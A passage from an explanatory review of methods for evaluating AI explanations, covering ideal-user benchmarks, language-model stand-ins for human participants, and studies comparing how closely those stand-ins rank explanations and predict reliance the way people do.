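The human-complementary value is calculated by showing the ideal user only the doctors' decisions. Here that user would copy the doctors, because 19 of their 30 biopsies find the disease. If fewer than half did, the ideal user would order no biopsies and average 0.50. The doctors would then average less than 0.50, and an explanation could help them by more than the theoretic value. But telling them how common the disease is might help as much.

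The explanation does not affect the first two values. An explainer computes its explanation from the scan and the verdict, so an ideal user who already has both learns nothing from it. Anyone who expects explanations to help therefore assumes that users fall short of the ideal. The theoretic value is also the same for every explanation method as a result, so it can't be used to rank them.

To compare methods, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal user would gain from the explanation without the scan. Suppose a heat map lights up for the first three groups of patients and stays dark for the fourth. An ideal user who saw only the map would order 50 biopsies, find 35 cases and average 0.60. If the user also saw the doctors' decisions, the average would still be 0.60, 0.06 more than the decisions achieve alone. The map therefore contains enough information to make up 0.06 of the 0.10 that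 the doctors are missing, though real doctors might gain more or less than that.

Each real scan is unique rather than one of four kinds, so an ideal user who had learned from one outcome per scan would seem to know every answer. The researchers avoid this by using an algorithm to group similar cases and checking that the result holds on held-out data. The ideal user's performance is then the best possible only for people who see just the groups, and a doctor who sees the whole scan could do better. The researchers therefore recommend showing participants the grouped evidence. The older studies they reanalyse showed people the original texts, so the upper limits for those studies are approximate.

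### What the gap between ideal and real users reveals

With real hospital data on heart problems, the theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline. A simple program made the "human" decisions by applying rules to findings in the radiology reports, and no doctors took part.

The two reanalysed studies did have human participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). In the other study, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements missed, and their effects ranged from −2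 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted this weak result, but they tested it on only two studies, whose outcomes they already knew.

In the hotel study, highlighting ten words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), nearly as much as highlighting the right ones, perhaps because the highlights made people read more carefully. The three values measure how much people gained, but not whether the gain came from the explanation's content.

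The last application is in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations. Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The user sees a prompt and text generated by one of the models, and has to decide which model wrote it. The explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the model's internal activity into features. The explanation lists one to five of the most important features, each described in words.

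Three features gave an ideal user about 96% of the available value, and a fourth and fifth added almost nothing. The actual user's accuracy did not measurably improve with one or two features, but it rose by 2 points with three, 3 points with four and 4 points with five. A designer who used the ideal user to find the shortest sufficient explanation would have stopped at three features and missed half of the actual user's improvement.

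The actual user was the language model Qwen3-14B, which had also written the feature descriptions. Only the instructions that came with an explanation told it to act as a security analyst, and this difference may have affected its answers. The researchers took the remaining gap as a sign that users need training to get more out of the features. That may be true of Qwen3-14B, but the experiment doesn't show how human auditors would do.

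The two ideal values are most useful before a study begins. If the theoretic value is small, no explanation can help much with the decision. If it is large but the human-complementary value is small, people are already using the evidence well. If both are large and the explanation still has little effect, people are missing some of the possible benefit, perhaps because they misread the explanation, ignored it or ran out of time. The two values don't distinguish these causes, but cognitive simulations such as CoAX are meant to.

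A large gap also doesn't prove that a better explanation exists. The ideal user knows exactly how common the disease is for each kind of scan, and perhaps no explanation can give a doctor that knowledge. Guo and colleagues sketch less capable users to show how explanations could help. One sees only a blurred version of the evidence, and another has the right beliefs but chooses erratically. A third has no idea how the evidence or the AI's verdicts relate to the disease, and can benefit only if the explanation states the odds directly. Choosing an explanation for one of these users requires knowing how that user falls short.

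### From trained stand-ins to language models

A stand-in user does not have to be ideal. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen and colleagues trained an algorithm to do the user's task from the information a user would see, and compared explanations by how accurate the algorithm became. This takes little time or money and gives a definite answer. But such an algorithm learns from many solved cases, while a person sees a few and draws on other knowledge.

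Guo and colleagues add that this kind of test measures only how much information an explanation contains about the answer. A note that the AI is unreliable gives little information about whether a particular patient is ill, but it could still be the most useful thing to tell a doctor who has examined the patient and is deciding whether to overrule the AI.

Language models have general knowledge and can read the same instructions as a human participant. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a system's internal activity through a limited number of concepts, each represented by a few words. The systems being explained were text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography.

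The test is a form of forward simulation. The stand-in first reads a description of the task, which may include the concepts that matter most for each profession. It then sees some example biographies with the classifier's outputs, and sometimes with the concepts behind each output. It then predicts the outputs for new biographies, which come without explanations because these might give the answers away. The score is the proportion of outputs it predicts correctly.

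Scores from an easy dataset and a hard one aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each combination of dataset, classifier and other settings as a voter that ranks the methods. One method beats another if more voters rank it higher. Using GPT-4o-mini in place of people, they ran 24,560 settings for about $7, less than an hour's pay for one human participant in many countries.

The results differed from those of tests without a reader. Singular value decomposition, a mathematical technique for extracting concepts, did well on several standard measures of faithfulness and simplicity but gave the language models standing in for people less useful concepts. The ranking of methods was consistent when Gemini models replaced GPT-4o-mini, so it is less likely to reflect a quirk of one model, but different language models can share the same mistakes. The researchers present testing with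 language models as a way to decide which human studies are worth running.

### Stand-ins that don't need the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that stand-ins can score well in forward simulation without being taught anything about the classifier, even though a good score is supposed to show that the explanation taught them something. They repeated the ConSim tests with newer open models and obtained a broadly similar ranking of methods. They also tested the stand-ins with only the task description and the class names, leaving out the explanations and the examples of the classifier's outputs. On several datasets, the stand-ins still predicted more than 70% of the outputs.

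The researchers had chosen the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A stand-in that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. To reach 70% it must also predict at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The likely reason is that the stand-in does the classification task itself. It classifies the person in a biography as a surgeon, for example, and gives that label as its prediction of the classifier's output. When a text is misleading, the stand-in may make the same mistake as the classifier. On a collection of film reviews, the stand-ins gave the true label almost every time, with or without explanations. These reviews have only two possible labels, so the stand-ins' score had to be close to 50% however good the explanations were.

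Other results also suggest that the explanations had little influence. For one set of medical professions, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The stand-in averaged 71.2% with both methods. Telling it explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the labels were easily confused, such as anger and annoyance, and the stand-in couldn't simply work out the answer.

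People do something similar when they project their own beliefs onto a classifier. But a language model trained on millions of biographies may have little difficulty with a text that a person finds hard. The model would then seem not to need an explanation that the person does need.

ConSim's remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2". The language model standing in for a person can still tell that someone is a surgeon, but it can only guess which label the classifier uses for surgeons unless it learns this from the examples and explanations.

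Poché and colleagues show that replacing class names with anonymous labels creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation method that uses the original class names as its concepts. With ordinary labels, its explanations are empty, because they attribute the classifier's choice of "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon". With anonymous labels, the language model standing in for a person can learn from the explanations that Class 1 means surgeons, and go back to classifying the texts itself. This method got the best scores of all, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words such as "scalpel" and "operating theatre" also reveal what the class is.

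The researchers recommend including this empty method in every anonymised test. A serious method that scores no higher may do well only by revealing the labels. They also suggest using harder tasks and more cases where the classifier is wrong, since a stand-in that just gives the true label will fail on those.

The language models that stood in for people in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning. More capable models might follow explanations better, but they would also be better at doing the task without them. The smallest effects of explanations in these tests therefore don't show that people would find the same explanations useless.

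### Fourteen models compared with five human studies

Testing whether substitutes rank explanations as people do requires human data. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published studies and gave them to 14 multimodal language models, which can read both images and text. For each model, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the explanations in the same order as people did and −1 if it reverses that order.

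| What the explanations were for | Number compared | Average rank correlation (95% interval) | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a rule | 3 | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) | −0.50 and 1.00 |
| Using AI advice about people's incomes | 3 | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) | 0.50 and 1.00 |
| Persuading someone to see a film | 6 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) | 0.41 and 0.90 |
| Helping medical staff improve an AI system | 3 | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) | −0.50 and 1.00 |
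| Advice on reversing a loan refusal | See below | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 0.15 and 0.76 |
| All five | | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.67) | 0.31 and 0.88 |

GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88 (0.66 to 0.90). Newer or larger models weren't reliably better. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for teaching and for AI advice, but its correlation for improving an AI system was −0.50 (−1.00 to 0.51).

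Three of the studies compared only three explanations or conditions, which can be ranked in six ways. A random ranking would exactly match the human one a sixth of the time and correlate positively with it half the time. The 14 models exactly matched the human ranking in 18 of these 42 tests, compared with the seven expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that the models had learned something about people, though weaker than 42 independent tests would provide, because language models learn from much the same text.

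The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human rankings, because Kenny and colleagues resampled the models' answers but treated those rankings as fixed. In the teaching study, people got 63.6% of questions right after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after none. Another group of people might have produced a different order, and a stand-in that matched the first group would then disagree with the second.

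The loan test compared the models with people only indirectly, because the original materials were unavailable. The researchers generated 200 new plans from German credit data and checked whether models were less willing to follow plans with larger changes, and all of them were. But participants in the original study, by Tominaga and colleagues, became less willing only up to a point, after which larger changes made little difference, so a model with a perfect correlation of 1 would be unlike them.

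The researchers left a second task about AI advice, matching biographies to professions, out of their main results. The models did so well unaided that explanations could improve little, the same problem that undermined the ConSim tests. Published results can also end up in a model's training data. When Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the ratings from the film study, its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21), so memory probably doesn't explain its success there.

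They recommend running at least 100 trials per comparison, after which a model's ranking usually settles. The settled ranking may still differ from the human one. They advise using models to shorten the list of candidates and then testing the remaining candidates on people.

### The right order with the wrong numbers

A high rank correlation can hide very large errors. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce a study in which 50 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The questions covered five subjects, and the openings expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence, making 15 combinations.

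The next table shows how well four language models reproduced the human reliance rates for these combinations. Wang and Hu measured the probability each model assigned to relying on the answer. The last two rows are for comparison. The first predicts the average human rate for each level of confidence and ignores the subject. The second estimates how closely another group of 50 people would match the original group.

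| | Rank correlation with people | Average error in reliance rate (points) | Average error in differences between subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.40 | 43.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.88 | 35.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.87 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small | 0.84 | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Human average for each level of confidence | 0.94 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Another 50 people (estimate) | – | 2.5 | 3.5 |

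When the AI sounded certain about a question on law, people relied on it 83% of the time, while Qwen 32B relied on it 5.5% of the time and Qwen 72B 1.8%. The models' rank correlations with people are still high because confidence affects people's reliance much more than the subject does. People relied on about 87% of confident answers and 9% of hesitant ones. A prediction based only on people's preference for confident answers would get a rank correlation of 0.94, higher than any model's.

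The last column, which shows the error in the differences between subjects, is the harder test. A designer who wanted to know in which subjects people rely too much on an AI would need these differences, and all four models' estimates of them were less accurate than assuming there were none. Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. When Wang and Hu gave another model, Phi 3.5 mini, a variety of personalities, its average error in reliance rates fell from 38 points to 20, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10 to 17.

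Wang and Hu tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but none of the most capable ones. They also had to guess which opening went with which question in the original study, and they had no records of individual participants. The human differences between subjects were small, and only 8 of 30 were clearly larger than chance. The study is therefore better evidence of the size of the models' errors than of whether they could pick out the right subjects.

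### Stand-ins that resemble some people more than others

A stand-in's average error can also hide which behaviour it gets wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers dealing with the same AI agent. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people. GPT-4o scored 84 for how it shared information but 32 for its communication style. On the same two measures, different groups of people compared with each other scored 98 and 87.

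Some of the differences would matter for explanations that adapt during a conversation. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, compared with 7.3% for people. An explainer that waits for signs of confusion would get twice as many from GPT-4o, so testing it with GPT-4o could overstate how well it notices confusion in real users.

The size of the error also depends on which people the simulated user replaces. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's success when serving simulated customers with its success when serving people from four countries. Among American participants, the average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, it was 13.0 and 18.9 points for these two groups, 18.9 for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and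 15.6 for Kenyans. Each group had only about 40 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Both studies used customer-service tasks, and neither compared explanations. But if a stand-in responds to explanations more like one group of people than another, using it to choose explanations would favour the group it resembles, and its average agreement with people wouldn't reveal this.

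### When the right order is enough

Despite these errors, a stand-in can still be good enough for choosing between two explanations. Kenny and colleagues compare it to a faulty thermometer, which can show which of two rooms is warmer even if both readings are too high. If the stand-in's error for each explanation is its score minus the human score, it will certainly put explanations A and B in the right order when

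|error for A − error for B| < |human score for A − human score for B|.

In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 59.0% without explanations. A stand-in that scored 15 points too high in both conditions would keep them in the right order. One that scored 12 points too high with the explanations and 18 points too high without them would reverse the order, scoring 75.6% with them and 77.0% without. Language models that can do the task unaided are prone to the second error, because their scores drop less than people's do when the explanations are removed.

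Reproducing individual people is much harder than ranking explanations. The substitute would have to predict who succeeds with which explanation, and errors that cancel in an average would all count. A correct ranking requires only that the errors are similar for the explanations being compared. Ranking is also easier when the explanations differ greatly in how well they work. Across 26 comparisons in four of the human studies, Kenny and colleagues found that more models agreed with people when the difference measured in people was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54).

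A stand-in that ranks explanations in the right order is enough for a designer who has to give everyone the same explanation, or who has twenty candidates and can test only three on people. In the second case, the ranking can contain some mistakes because a human study will follow, as long as the stand-in doesn't discard the best candidates.

A stand-in that only ranks explanations correctly isn't enough for deciding whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read, since that depends on how much it helps. A correct average ranking also isn't enough for tailoring explanations to different users. In the invented example of novices and experts, a stand-in could correctly rank the short rule above the table of weights on average without showing that experts do much better with the table.

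Ranking also becomes less reliable as an explainer searches through more candidates, because it will increasingly favour those that the stand-in overrates. Suppose a thousand explanations all give people an accuracy of 60%, and the stand-in's scores for them vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will typically be about 76%, although that explanation is no better for people than the rest.

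The surest way to check a stand-in is to use it to choose explanations and then test those explanations on people, much as Huang and colleagues tested each combination of assumed and actual users. When Shu and colleagues ran this check on their hints for recognising AI-written posts, people did worse with hints fitted to a language model's decisions than with hints fitted to human decisions.
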